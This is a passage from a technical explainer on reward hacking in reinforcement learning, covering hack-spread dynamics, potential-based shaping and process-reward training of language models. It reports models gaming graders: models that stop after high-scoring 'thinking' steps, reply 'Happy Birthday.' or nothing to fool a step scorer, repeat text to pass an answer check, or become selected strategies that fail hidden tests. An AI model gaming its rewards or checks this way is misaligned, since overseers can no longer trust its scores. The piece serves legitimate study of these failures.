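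A hack with a probability of 1% has log-odds of −4.6, which must rise to 0 for it to reach 50%. If the hack earns 1 and honest work earns 0.35, roughly the share of problems that Wong and colleagues' model solved when hacking broke out, this takes 4.6 / 0.65, or 7.1 time units. If partial credit raises the average for honest work to 0.6, it takes 4.6 / 0.4, or 11.5 time units. The 0.6 is invented, and the length of a time unit depends on the learning rate, so only the ratio of the two times is meaningful.

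In this model, partial credit delays the hack but doesn't prevent it, because the hack keeps becoming more common as long as it earns more reward. The delay could still help in practice if training ends first or if the designer uses the time to close the loophole.

The model greatly simplifies training. It assumes that every attempt fits one of the two strategies, that their average rewards never change, and that training follows the equation exactly, with no randomness in what the agent tries. It also uses raw rewards, whereas GRPO divides them by their standard deviation. In real training, honest attempts can improve, and partial credit may help them improve. If they came to earn the full reward every time, the hack would stop becoming more common.

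A theorem supports using the replicator equation to model learning. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) presents this theorem, which Börgers and Sarin proved in 1997. For a simple trial-and-error rule, learning over any fixed period approaches the replicator equation as the learning steps shrink. Language-model training takes larger steps and uses different rules, so the theorem does not cover it.

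### Why the starting rate can matter more than density

The equation changes if training adjusts the numbers from which a policy computes its probabilities. A common way of turning such numbers, called logits, into probabilities is the softmax function, which gives each strategy a probability proportional to $e$ raised to the power of its logit. Ordinary gradient ascent then changes a strategy's logit by its advantage multiplied by its probability. A rare strategy gets a small update even if it pays well, because the agent seldom tries it. For two strategies, the result is:

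$$\frac{dL}{dt} = 2p(1-p)\,(r_{\text{hack}} - r_{\text{honest}})$$

The extra factor considerably slows the spread of a rare hack. The table shows how long a hack that earns a reward of 1 takes to reach a probability of 50% under each equation. Times are comparable within a column but not between columns.

| Starting rate of hack | Average reward for honest work | Replicator equation | Softmax gradient |
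|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.35 | 7.1 | 83 |
| 1% | 0.60 | 11.5 | 135 |
| 0.1% | 0.35 | 10.6 | 779 |

Raising the reward for honest work from 0.35 to 0.6 makes the hack take 1.6 times as long to take over under either equation. Making the hack ten times rarer at the start makes the takeover 1.5 times as long under the replicator equation, but more than nine times as long under the softmax gradient. The case for focusing on the starting policy is therefore much stronger if real training behaves like the softmax gradient.

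Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives some evidence that it does. The company used an equation of the second kind to forecast how a language model's behaviour would change during GRPO training:

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\, \pi(1-\pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, and $g$ is how much more reward these attempts earn than the alternatives, measured in standard deviations of the group's rewards to account for GRPO's normalisation. The constant $\kappa\eta$ represents the speed of learning. Reflection estimated $\kappa\eta$ from one completed run and measured $\pi$ and $g$ on a few dozen groups of attempts before training.

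A related equation for reward predicts that it rises in proportion to the spread of scores within groups. Across 318 runs, its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for predictions based only on the best rewards the starting model could reach in several attempts. Reflection also used the behaviour equation to predict whether particular faults would grow or shrink under different rewards, then changed the rewards to suppress faults such as unnecessary formatting.

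The 318-run test is about gains in reward, so it is only indirect evidence about hidden strategies. The faults that Reflection AI forecast were also visible in samples from the start. If a hack is too rare to appear in a few dozen groups, the method has no starting rate or reward advantage to put into the equation.

Reflection's experience also shows that the starting policy matters. Its model rarely declined to answer factual questions, so the company trained it on examples of declining before rewarding it for doing so. In another case, the company shortened the example reasoning used before reinforcement learning and made it less formulaic. The model's initial conversation score did not change, but it rose much faster under the same reinforcement learning. A starting policy can therefore affect learning in ways that its initial score does not show.

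### When two strategies earn the same reward

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, proved two results about the softmax version. They treated a model as a mixture of fixed strategies and assumed that training changes only how often it uses each one. The probability of every strategy that earns less than the highest reward eventually falls to zero. If several strategies tie for the highest reward, any that starts out more common than another pulls further ahead of it.

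The second result follows from the update rule. Let strategies $i$ and $j$ have logits $\eta_i$ and $\eta_j$, probabilities $w_i$ and $w_j$, and the same maximum reward $r^*$. The difference between their logits changes at this rate:

$$\frac{d}{dt}(\eta_i - \eta_j) = (w_i - w_j)(r^* - \bar{r})$$

The last factor is positive as long as the agent still uses a worse strategy, so if $i$ is more common, its lead grows. Under the replicator equation, two strategies with equal rewards instead keep the same ratio.

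This may help explain why the model never turned to hacking in four runs on easy problems. A constant difference in average reward would only delay hacking. But on problems the model can reliably solve, honest work and the hack earn the same reward, and honest work starts out far more common. Training would therefore reinforce honest work more, and the model might stop trying the hack. Wong and colleagues did not test this explanation.

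The research group Geodesic simulated how an agent's starting policy affects what it learns through reinforcement learning. The agent can fail, do a task faithfully or hack it. Faithful work succeeds 80% of the time and the hack always succeeds. Training leads to the hack if the two start out equally likely, but if the hack starts out rare enough, the agent first learns to do the task faithfully.

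Suppose an agent initially fails 89% of the time for a reward of 0, works faithfully 10% of the time for 0.8 and hacks 1% of the time for 1. Its average reward is 0.09. The first update for each behaviour is its probability times the difference between its reward and this average. That gives 0.10 × 0.71, or 0.071, for faithful work and 0.01 × 0.91, or about 0.009, for the hack. Faithful work therefore grows almost eight times as fast at first. With exact updates and enough training, however, the hack still takes over because it earns more.

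Real training uses a limited sample of attempts, so luck also matters. In Geodesic's simulations, agents that started from the same policy could learn different strategies, particularly with small groups and large learning steps. A starting policy that led to faithful work under exact updates sometimes led to the hack because the agent happened to sample it early. Comparing two rewards therefore requires repeated runs with different seeds, even when all runs start from the same model.

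Another version of the simulation gives the agent two motivations that produce identical behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Both earn the same reward, so whichever is more common at the start becomes dominant. Grading the behaviour more finely or rewarding it more often would not help, because both motivations would still earn the same reward.

Barzdukas and colleagues produced a similar effect in real language models. They first trained a 1-billion-parameter model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answered correctly when the question was labelled A and refused when it was labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. The model used each character about half the time.

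They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on questions with label A, rewarding only correct answers. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on label A and fell from 40% to zero on label B, although the questions were the same. The researchers saw the same pattern in three other models, including one with 27 billion parameters. A designer who looked only at the training rewards would see steady improvement and miss the refusals.

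The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can select between existing strategies without teaching a new skill. It does not show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers put both characters into the model. Geodesic likewise presents its simulations as illustrations rather than proof. The simulations have only a few possible actions and one task, and their exact results depend on the softmax rule.

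### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

When training includes many tasks, a strategy also has an advantage if it works on more than one of them. *Physics of RL* uses this idea to study when training produces a *reward-seeker*, a model that habitually thinks about how to obtain reward and acts accordingly. A model can earn high rewards without this kind of thinking, for example by learning separate habits for each task.

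The post's mathematical model divides attempts into those that involve reward-seeking and those that rely on such local skills. If $p$ is the probability of reward-seeking in an environment, the average reward is

$$R = p\,s_{\text{seek}} + (1-p)\,s_{\text{local}}$$

where $s_{\text{seek}}$ and $s_{\text{local}}$ are the average rewards for the two kinds of attempt. Both can improve with training. Reward-seeking starts out rare but earns more. It becomes more common while this advantage lasts, and meanwhile local skills improve and may remove the advantage. The outcome depends on which happens faster.

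Adding environments can change the outcome if reward-seeking transfers between them and local skills do not. Training in each environment then helps make reward-seeking more common in all the others, while a local skill improves only through practice in its own environment. In the simulations, reward-seeking took over once the number of environments passed a threshold. The threshold was higher when reward-seeking was rarer at the start, rising by about the same factor for each tenfold fall in the starting rate.

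This result is derived from equations, not measured in language models. It depends on reward-seeking having an initial advantage and transferring better than local skills. The mathematical model treats each attempt as either reward-seeking or not, and adds up the effects of different environments. It gives reward-seeking no drawback, although thinking about the reward takes up tokens that a language model could use for the task. Some ordinary skills, such as arithmetic, also transfer widely, so varied training could favour them too.

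*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) presents a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several training set-ups and models. It predicts that, with the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Holding compute constant separates the effect of variety from that of longer training. The prediction does not indicate whether a broadly useful strategy is good or bad, and partial credit would not remove the advantage of a strategy that earns more in every environment.

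Evidence that reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an effect that vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce in the open model Olmo 3. That attempt does not test the prediction about variety, because it compared versions of a model before and after reinforcement learning rather than comparing narrower with more varied training.

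## Do added rewards change the best strategy?

Training tends to favour the strategy that earns the most reward, so an added reward is most dangerous when it changes which strategy earns the most. Researchers ran into this problem in the 1990s and soon found a form of added reward that provably avoids it. However, the conditions for this guarantee are easy to break, and this form of reward has no effect in the most common way of training language models.

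### Two agents that went in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and lost none on the way back.

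Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a simple example of added rewards changing the best strategy. An agent moves along a row of four positions that leads to a goal. It loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every step forward from one position to the next. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the agent gains a point each time it goes forward and back. Going straight to the goal earns 106 points in total. If future rewards aren't discounted and there is no time limit, the agent can earn more by going back and forth for long enough.

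The boat-racing agent did much the same in the commercial game *CoastRunners*, where players score by hitting targets along the course. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who describe the experiment in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), had assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

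DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy from finishing the race to going in circles. The bicycle's designers could keep a reward for arriving and correct only the hints, but *CoastRunners* did not directly reward progress around the course, so the hints were effectively the whole reward. A designer would have to add a reward for finishing before there was a correct best strategy to preserve.

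### Rewards that cancel over a round trip

The bicycle's reward gave points for progress and took none back when the agent undid it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to balance the two. The designer gives each state $s$, meaning each situation the agent can be in, a number $\Phi(s)$ called its *potential*. States that look closer to success usually get a higher one. The added reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one:

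$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In Klassen's row of positions, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 still add 3 points for a step forward, but they also subtract 3 for a step back. An agent that steps forward and back now loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added any rewards.

The same cancellation happens over any episode. If the episode visits states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$, the discounted sum of the added rewards is

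$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \gamma^i F(s_i, s_{i+1}) = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \left( \gamma^{i+1}\Phi(s_{i+1}) - \gamma^i \Phi(s_i) \right) = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each state between the start and the end adds its potential to the sum when the agent enters and subtracts it when the agent leaves. The two terms have the same discount, so they cancel and the sum *telescopes*, leaving only the start and end terms. If the designer sets the potential at the end to zero, the added rewards always come to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the agent's choices cannot affect.

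Potential-based shaping stops Loop from gaining added reward in the invented task. Here the potential is the number of checkpoints between the start and the agent's current position, with no discount. Loop crosses the first checkpoint six times, alternately forwards and backwards, so it earns +1 three times and −1 three times, for a total of zero. Finish earns +1 for each of its three checkpoints, then loses 3 when the episode ends and the potential drops to zero, so its added rewards also total zero.

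| Strategy | Completion reward only | With +1 per crossing | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Loop | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Fake | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The last column equals the first because the starting potential is zero. A different starting potential would shift all three returns by the same amount. The agent still gets a reward as soon as it crosses a checkpoint, which is the early feedback the designer wanted.

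The theorem also covers environments with random outcomes. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. Applying the telescoping sum from $s$ onward gives the corresponding value under the shaped reward:

$$Q^*_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

The subtracted term depends on the state but not on the action, so the ranking of actions stays the same in every state. According to Klassen's slides, the same relation holds for any policy, not just the best one. A policy that falls slightly short of the best return under the shaped reward therefore falls short by the same amount under the original.

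Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the rewards, apart from multiplying them all by a positive number, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. A bonus of a different form may be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to know enough about the task to show it.

### Conditions that are easy to break

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), which adapts the theorem to process rewards, notes that the added reward must use the same discount factor as the return. In Loop, suppose the agent crosses the first checkpoint at step 2, turns round at step 3 and crosses back at step 4, with a discount factor of 0.95. The correct formula gives added rewards of 0.95, −0.05 and −1, which after discounting become 0.903, −0.045 and −0.857 and add up to zero. If the designer leaves $\gamma$ out of the formula, the added rewards are 1, 0 and −1. The loss comes after the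 gain and is discounted more, so the round trip earns 0.093.

The potential must also be zero wherever an episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which nonzero final potentials change the best strategy. One final state has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and another has no reward and a potential of 1,000. From a neighbouring state with zero potential, entering the first gives the agent $100 + 10\gamma$ and entering the second gives it $1000\gamma$. For any discount factor $\gamma$ above about 0.1, the agent prefers the state with no reward.

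Setting the final potential to zero keeps the added rewards from changing the best strategy, because the agent then loses whatever it gained by reaching a high potential. An earlier proposal was to cancel only the added reward for the last move. Grześ points out that this does not help, because the designer could have put the same misleading potentials on the states just before the end.

Time limits make this condition easy to overlook. When a training program stops an episode after a fixed number of steps, the last state counts as a final state, even if the agent often passes through it in other episodes. Its potential must be zero in the episode that stops there but can keep its usual value in the others. Grześ also shows that when several agents learn together, a non-zero final potential can create a stable combination of strategies that the original game did not have.

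Many practical bonuses do not have the required form. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studies rewards written by language models for tasks with sparse rewards, and states that these rewards carry no guarantee. Some penalise the agent for making no progress, and none corrects for the discount. Bonuses repeated at every step can favour long episodes. Giving each milestone's bonus only once prevents the agent from collecting it repeatedly, but can still change which path is best. If a legitimate shortcut in the invented task bypassed the first checkpoint, a one-time bonus for reaching that checkpoint could make the longer route earn more reward.

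*HarnessMDP* (2026) trains a controller for the software that runs a language-model agent. It reaches a similar conclusion about bonuses for particular action patterns, proving that they can change the best controller. It also proves that potential-based rewards leave the best controller unchanged if the final potential is zero. In its experiments, the potential is zero everywhere, so the controller learns only from the quality of the finished task.

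### What the theorem leaves open

Potential-based shaping preserves the best strategy under the original reward, even if the designer wanted a different one. In the version of the invented task with a discount of 0.95 and the reward given on acceptance, Fake had a higher return than Finish. Correct shaping would subtract the same amount from both, so Fake would still have the higher return. This kind of shaping keeps the added reward from creating new hacks, but it doesn't remove hacks that the original reward already allowed.

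The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a learner will find the best strategy in a limited amount of training. For a learner that estimates a value for each action, such as one using Q-learning, Wiewiora (2011) showed that adding potential-based rewards produces the same updates as leaving the rewards alone and adding the potentials to the initial value estimates. A good potential therefore improves the learner's initial estimates, but a bad one adds errors that the learner has to unlearn.

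The ideal potential for a state is the highest expected return available from it. According to Klassen's slides, every optimal value under the shaped reward would then be zero, which would make learning easy. But a designer who knew the highest expected returns would already know how to act, so in practice the potential has to be an estimate. In the slides' example, an agent collects numbered flags in order on a grid, and the estimate depends on how many it has collected. The state has to record that number, since the agent's position alone does not show its progress.

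*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated humanoid robot learning to run, notes that most tests of potential-based shaping used grids or other simple systems. Most successes in robotics relied on direct shaping rewards, which are not guaranteed to preserve the best policy. The designers could at least watch the robot to see whether it was walking properly, but a long piece of reasoning is harder to check.

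### Valid shaping has no effect on whole-response comparisons

The theorem has an awkward consequence for language models trained with GRPO. All attempts in a group start from the same prompt $x$, and the total reward usually has no discount. If valid shaping adds a reward at every step and the final potential is zero, attempt $i$ has a total of

$$r_i' = r_i - \Phi(x)$$

The shaping lowers every attempt's total by the same amount. It also lowers the group's mean by that amount and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. Every group-relative advantage therefore stays the same:

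$$A_i' = \frac{\left(r_i - \Phi(x)\right) - \left(\bar r - \Phi(x)\right)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)} = A_i$$

Suppose one attempt in a group of four earns 1 and the others earn 0. If the prompt has a potential of 0.3, the added rewards lower every total by 0.3, to 0.7 for the successful attempt and −0.3 for the others. The successful attempt is still 0.75 above the mean. GRPO in its usual form, as described in *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), applies a single advantage based on this difference to every token of the response. The timing of the added rewards therefore has no effect, and the model learns exactly what it would have learned without them.

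Valid shaping therefore cannot help with groups in which every attempt fails, because all the failures still have equal totals. An added reward that gives them different totals is not potential-based shaping with a zero final potential, so the theorem does not guarantee that the best strategy stays the same. Such a reward may still be safe, but the designer has to argue that from the details of the task. For example, the word-overlap reward for search agents gives its highest score to an exact match.

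*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) trains with GRPO and adds a bonus that can change the best policy, although the paper presents it as a potential-based reward that cannot. The bonus comes from a model that scores the quality of the reasoning. In the paper's derivation, the prompt has a score of zero and the step rewards add up to the score of the completed response. That score is a non-zero final potential, which Grześ showed can change the policy. The guarantee requires a final potential of zero, but then the bonus would add nothing to the total reward. The bonus therefore affects training only because it breaks this condition, though rewarding well-reasoned answers may still be sensible.

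Shaping can make a difference if training assigns credit step by step. Without a discount, each step's credit is then the final reward minus the potential of the state before that step. Suppose the potential estimates the chance of success. A three-step attempt has potentials of 0.5 at the start, 0.2 after the first step and 0.8 after the second. If the attempt succeeds and earns 1, its steps get credits of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, so the second step, which rescued a poor position, gets the most.

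The first step also gets positive credit here because the attempt succeeded, even though the step made success less likely. Only 20% of attempts that reach the same position succeed, so over many attempts the first step's credit averages 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. In this way, shaping can make the learning signal less noisy without changing which strategy is best. But this depends on the algorithm. The step-scored variant in *DeepSeekMath* subtracts the group's mean step score from each step's score before summing, so the total would depend on the number of steps and the shaping would no longer cancel.

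### How summed scores favour thinking over solving

Models that score reasoning steps usually rate each step for correctness rather than for how much it changes the chance of success. Summing these scores does not cancel the intermediate terms, as summing changes in the chance of success would, so extra high-scoring steps raise the total.

In an example from Cheng and colleagues' training runs, the model had to rotate one complex number around another. It wrote three steps of preliminary thinking and then six solution steps, some of them wrong. The table shows each step's score and the credit it would get under two rules. The first adds the step's score to all later scores, and the second is a softened version of the rule that counts only the worst step. The figures leave out the usual comparison with other attempts.

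| Step | Score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the worst-step rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, thinking | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2, thinking | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3, thinking | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4, solution | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5, solution | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6, solution | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7, solution | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8, solution | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
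| 9, solution | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Under the sum, all three thinking steps get positive credit and all six solution steps get negative credit. Even step 4, which scored 0.90, gets negative credit because mistakes follow it. Training on this attempt makes the model more likely to think about the problem and less likely to begin solving it. If it stops after step 3, it keeps the high scores and avoids the low ones.

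The average step score rises as the model stops attempting solutions, so this strategy is hidden from a designer who looks only at that score. Runs that used the sum collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, their average on five mathematics tests had fallen to about 30%, compared with 39.5% for the untrained model. Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

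### Valuing a solution by its worst step

Cheng and colleagues took their alternative from the way researchers use step scores to choose among finished solutions. A common method there is to judge each solution by its lowest-scoring step, since one mistake can invalidate the rest. If $r_t$ is the score of step $t$ and $w$ is the worst of the $n$ steps, the credit for step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

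In practice, the researchers used a smooth version of this rule. They multiplied each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores, then summed the results as usual:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

As the constant $T$ approaches zero, the worst step's weight approaches 1 and the other weights approach 0. The table above uses $T = 1$, but training used $T = 0.1$. In the example, every step gets negative credit, and step 5, the first mistake, gets the most negative credit. An answer check would also have discouraged the whole attempt but could not have singled out step 5.

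Unlike potential-based shaping, the worst-step rule replaces the goal of a correct answer with the goal of having no bad steps, and the same strategy is not guaranteed to be best for both. The evidence for the rule is experimental. The researchers trained a scorer on the human step labels published by Lightman and colleagues, then trained three models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. One version of the training used only the scorer's step scores, another used only an answer check, and a third combined step scores with an answer check on a randomly chosen 10% of the problems.

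| Starting model | Untrained | Step scores only | Answer check only | Step scores and 10% checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

The figures are average percentages of correct answers on five tests, for the best checkpoint saved in each run. The combination came first with all three starting models. Its largest lead, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, depends heavily on AMC23, a test of only 40 problems, on which the combined model scored 82.5% and the other two trained versions each scored 60%. Without AMC23, the averages for that starting model are 46.0% for the combination, 45.4% for step scores only and 45.3% for the answer check only. With each of the other two starting models, the combination still leads step scores alone by about 2.5 percentage points without AMC23.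 The safer conclusion is that step scores can replace most of the answer checks without loss, and that a few checks help.

### What the worst-step rule leaves unsolved

The few checks did more to prevent reward hacking than to improve accuracy. In runs trained only on step scores, Cheng and colleagues logged answer correctness without using it for training. Around training step 270, correctness fell sharply while the step-score reward rose. They saw the same pattern in every experiment that relied only on step scores.

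The models had learned to answer with an irrelevant phrase such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or with an empty response. The scorer processes text from left to right, so its score for a harmless opening cannot reflect the missing solution, and that score is high. The worst-step rule does not prevent this, because it takes the minimum over only the steps that exist, and each additional step can lower that minimum but never raise it. A model trained on minimums can therefore gain by leaving out steps that might score badly, whereas one trained on sums gains by adding steps that score well.

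Cheng and colleagues found that the way attempts are compared can also make training favour too few steps. At first, they compared each step's reward with the average step reward of the other attempts in the group. When two responses had the same overall reward, the one with more steps lost more in the comparison. The model therefore learned to put its entire response into one step, which defeats the purpose of scoring steps. Comparing at the token level, with a fixed maximum length in the calculation, removed this bias.

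The three hacks had different causes. Thinking without solving came from the credit rule, writing one enormous step came from the comparison between attempts, and giving no solution at all came from the scorer. Changing the credit rule fixed only the first. To address the empty responses, the researchers used checked answers for 10% of the problems, since "Happy Birthday." never matches the answer to a mathematics problem. They also suggest a scorer that writes out its assessment of a solution, but they did not test one.

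Answer checks can also be exploited. In a run that combined both kinds of reward and doubled the weight of the step scores, training collapsed at step 365. Just before that, the answer check began to accept long, highly repetitive responses as correct, and the model learned to repeat itself in only five updates. The researchers tried giving no reward to responses flagged by a measure of repetition, but this did not help much because the model learned to repeat content in ways the measure could not detect.

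### Letting the final check decide when step scores count

*VeriGate* limits the influence of the scorer in a different way. If some attempts at a problem pass the answer check and others fail, training ignores the step scores and uses ordinary GRPO. If all the attempts pass, the model learns nothing from that group, as usual. Only if they all fail do the step scores take over. The credit $c_{i,j}$ for step $j$ of attempt $i$ is then the sum of the scores from that step onward, and its advantage is

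$$A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar c}{\sigma(c)}$$

where $\bar c$ and $\sigma(c)$ are the mean and standard deviation of these sums over all steps of all attempts in the group. A strategy that pleases the scorer therefore cannot beat a correct answer in the same group. The step scores fill in only where GRPO would have had no reward signal.

Models often fail every attempt at a problem. Before training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters failed every attempt on 45.6% of the problems in one standard collection and 82.9% in a harder one. After one pass of GRPO training, the shares were still 39.9% and 78.2%.

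The paper reports average improvements over GRPO of about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter model. These are averages of relative gains, so tests with low scores count heavily. In percentage points, the average score over six tests rose by 3.0 for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one. More than two thirds of the smaller model's gain came from a single test.

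The comparisons with parts of the method removed are more informative. The table gives the smaller model's average percentage of correct answers across the same six tests.

| Training method | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| One combined step score for the whole response | 10.0 | 26.7 |
| Separate credit for each step (VeriGate) | 21.7 | 27.8 |

Ordinary GRPO averaged 24.8. Without the gate, both ways of using step scores did worse than this, but with the gate both did better. Giving each step separate credit added only about one point once the gate was in place, so most of the benefit came from limiting when the scorer could influence training.

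VeriGate succeeded with summed scores, even though Cheng and colleagues observed a collapse. Removing the later scores from each step's credit lowered VeriGate's average from 27.8 to 25.3. The gate is a likely reason for the difference, since it keeps the scorer out of groups with mixed results, but the two projects also used different scorers and different comparisons between attempts. VeriGate proves that its advantages stay the same if all the summed scores for a problem are increased by the same amount or multiplied by the same positive number. A style that raises all the sums equally therefore gains nothing, but padding one response with extra steps still can. If every score lies between 0 and 1, four steps scored 0.8 each give the first step a credit of 3.2, and eight such steps give it 6.4.

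The gate also hands control to the scorer on the hardest problems, where the scorer is least reliable. On an easier collection, its scores matched the correctness of solutions reasonably well. On the harder one, many correct solutions received low scores. The researchers looked at what happened on problems that the model still could not solve after a pass of GRPO training:

| Training method | Score from the training scorer | Score from a separate scorer | Correct answers |
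|---|---|---|---|
| One combined step score, no gate | 0.508 | 0.033 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.201 | 0.142 | 1.6% |

The model trained on the combined score had learned to get high scores from the scorer used in its training, but a scorer not used in training rated its solutions far lower. This second scorer rated VeriGate's solutions higher, which suggests less reward hacking and perhaps better reasoning, though VeriGate solved no more of these problems than the other model.

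All gated methods depend on a sound final check. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) builds a task with a faulty one. The model replaces each digit of an input with a code and joins the codes into a 12-digit answer. Every replacement must be right for the answer to be correct, but the check covers only the last two digits, so a response that gets only those right earns as much as a fully correct one. If some responses in a group pass this way and the rest fail, the results are mixed, so a gate like VeriGate's would leave the step scores unused and ordinary GRPO would reinforce the hack. If every response passes, all the advantages are zero and training no longer distinguishes the hack from a correct answer. The experiment therefore includes a method that audits some responses for full correctness, and only these audits bring information about the other ten digits into training.

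## Which strategies does exploration find first?

A sound final check can make the intended strategy earn the most reward, but the learner still has to find that strategy early enough to reinforce it. In the invented task, if only completion is rewarded and there is no discount, a learner that settles on Fake has explored too little. If the reward is given on acceptance and the discount factor is 0.95, a learner would choose Fake even after trying every strategy.

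Intermediate rewards can mislead exploration because the learner may start repeating rewarded behavior before it has seen the alternatives. Leaving them out creates a different problem. Catacora Ocana and colleagues explain that an agent that has never received a reward sees the same expected return everywhere, so it has no reason to prefer any action and keeps choosing at random. If it then succeeds by chance, it reinforces whatever it happened to be doing.

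How often a model uses a strategy at the start of training does not fully determine what it learns. In the programming experiments of *SimHack*, a higher initial rate of hacking did not necessarily make hacking dominant sooner, and the same starting model developed very differently under different training settings.

### Games with misleading early rewards

Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues (*Deceptive Games*, 2018) designed simple video games whose rewards lead players away from the best strategy. In one game, the agent earns 2 points for killing a hostage and 1 for rescuing one, but only an agent that rescues all three hostages can defeat an enemy worth 14 points.

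In *"Superstition" in the Network* (2019), Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues tested a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, A2C, on four such games. They trained five agents per game for 5 million frames each. For comparison, they ran six planning programs, which can simulate the results of their moves but have only 40 milliseconds to choose each one. The table gives average scores, using only the largest of the three levels for DeceptiCoins.

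| Game | Early reward | Better strategy | A2C | Six planners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeceptiCoins | A few coins nearby, on a path that closes behind the agent | Take the other path, which has more coins | 2.0 | 1.2 to 4.0 |
| Flower | Picking flowers while they are small | Wait until each is worth 10 points | 229 | 7 to 605 |
| Invest | Keeping the coins collected at the start | Hand coins to three bankers, who later return more | 70 | 1 to 190 |
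| WaferThinMints | Eating mints for 1 point each | Eat late and stop at nine, because the tenth is fatal | −6.2 | −5.2 to 8.8 |

In DeceptiCoins, the agents learned the better path on the smallest level, took several times as long to learn it on the next, and settled for the nearby coins on the largest. In Flower, the agents were slow at first, which gave the flowers time to grow. Once they had learned an efficient circuit, they picked the flowers too early and their scores fell.

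In Invest, agents give coins to bankers and receive a larger sum much later. The green banker turns 3 coins into 5 after 30 time steps, the red one turns 7 into 15 after 60, and the blue one turns 5 into 10 after 90. Untrained agents invested with all three by accident and scored fairly well. They then learned to avoid the bankers, because handing over coins counts as an immediate loss. Later they began investing again, but only with the green banker, although the red one yields twice as much profit per step.

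After each investment, the agents also ran to a far corner and waited there for the money, which served no purpose and delayed their next investment. The trip took about as long as the payout took to arrive, so reaching the corner predicted the reward without causing it. Some agents used the top corner and others the bottom one. Bontrager and colleagues compare this to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's pigeons, which developed odd rituals when they received food at fixed times.

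The planners failed in different games. In WaferThinMints, a planner can simulate the next bite and find that it is fatal, while A2C has to learn this from a small bar on the screen. A2C scored below all six planners there, though its training had not finished converging. In Invest, five planners scored below 18, probably because they could not search far enough ahead to reach the payout. The sixth, Return42, learns a game's rules while playing and scored 190. Learning the rules this way is a weakness in WaferThinMints, where the value of a mint changes partway through, and Return42 scored −2.7.

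These games show that early rewards can trap a learner, but not how often this happens in tasks not designed as traps. The researchers used default settings and did not test versions with the misleading rewards removed. The trapped agents were not hacking the reward, because they earned less than they could have.

### Exploits that language models settle on

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) reports a similar trap in language models. Çağatan and Zhao converted small grid worlds to text and used GRPO to train models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on them. In some of these worlds, the agent trains on an observed reward, while a separate hidden score measures what the designer wants. The researchers conclude that the models are competent enough to head straight for the nearest reward, and so never try the safer strategy. Support for this explanation varies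 across their environments.

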